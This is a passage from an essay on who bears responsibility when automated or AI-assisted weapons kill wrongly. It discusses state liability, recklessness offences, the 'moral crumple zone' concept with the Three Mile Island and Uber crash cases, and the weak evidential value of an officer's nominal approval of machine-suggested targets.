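The usual reply is that people remain responsible for deciding to use the weapon. A commander can be held responsible for the results if the weapon's behaviour is predictable, or for launching something unpredictable near people whom the law protects. The expert group's December draft followed this reasoning. It stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and prohibited the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. ThePrint reported that the group's chair said some states wanted new rules to close "supposed accountability gaps".

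This reply removes much but not all of the gap. Suppose careful tests show that a weapon misidentifies one target in a thousand, and a commander reasonably accepts that risk. When the error happens, perhaps nobody is to blame. The same is true when a well-made shell has a hidden defect, and few people think this makes artillery unethical.

A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a war between states is responsible for everything its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. Compensation does not satisfy people who think a wrongful killing calls for punishment, because the state pays it and no individual is punished.

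Criminal law has a more immediate gap, which exists even when machines behave predictably. K. avoided prosecution mainly because he sincerely believed what an informant told him. An officer who sincerely believes a display reading "94 per cent" could use the same defence, and so could a superior who believed that the officer had checked. Both may be telling the truth even though they have together killed a civilian after a careless process. A crime of recklessness could cover some of these cases, especially if it extended to superiors who order a review process that plainly cannot work.

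### The moral crumple zone

An inquiry can also blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system may take the blame despite having had only limited control, and so protect the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. A car's crumple zone similarly absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

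One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators received much of the early blame, although a light on their control panel had misled them into thinking that a stuck-open valve was closed.

Responsibility for a death can be shared even when only one person is convicted. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car driving itself hit and killed a woman. Its software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. Uber had also given one person the tedious job of watching for rare errors. That safety driver was at fault for looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors did not charge Uber.

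An officer who approves targets from a list could end up in the same position. That officer's name is on the approval, but the decisions that made an error likely may be spread among an engineer who set the confidence threshold, a commander who demanded more targets and a staff that never updated its records.

An officer's formal approval of a target helps investigators find a witness and establish when the decision was made. But it is weak evidence that the officer made a real decision. It can also be misleading about who was responsible, because superiors can point to the officer's signature while the officer points to the software. Stop Killer Robots (2026) argues that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This goes too far as a general claim, since a commander can be accountable for launching a weapon that nobody controls afterwards. It is much more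 convincing when applied to the reviewer, who should not be blamed for errors they had no way of finding.

On balance, a nominal approval hinders accountability unless investigators also have records of the conditions in which the officer worked. An officer who approved without looking, despite having ten minutes, recent images and real power to refuse, deserves most of the blame. If the officer had 20 seconds and a superior who punished refusals, investigators should start with whoever set that pace.
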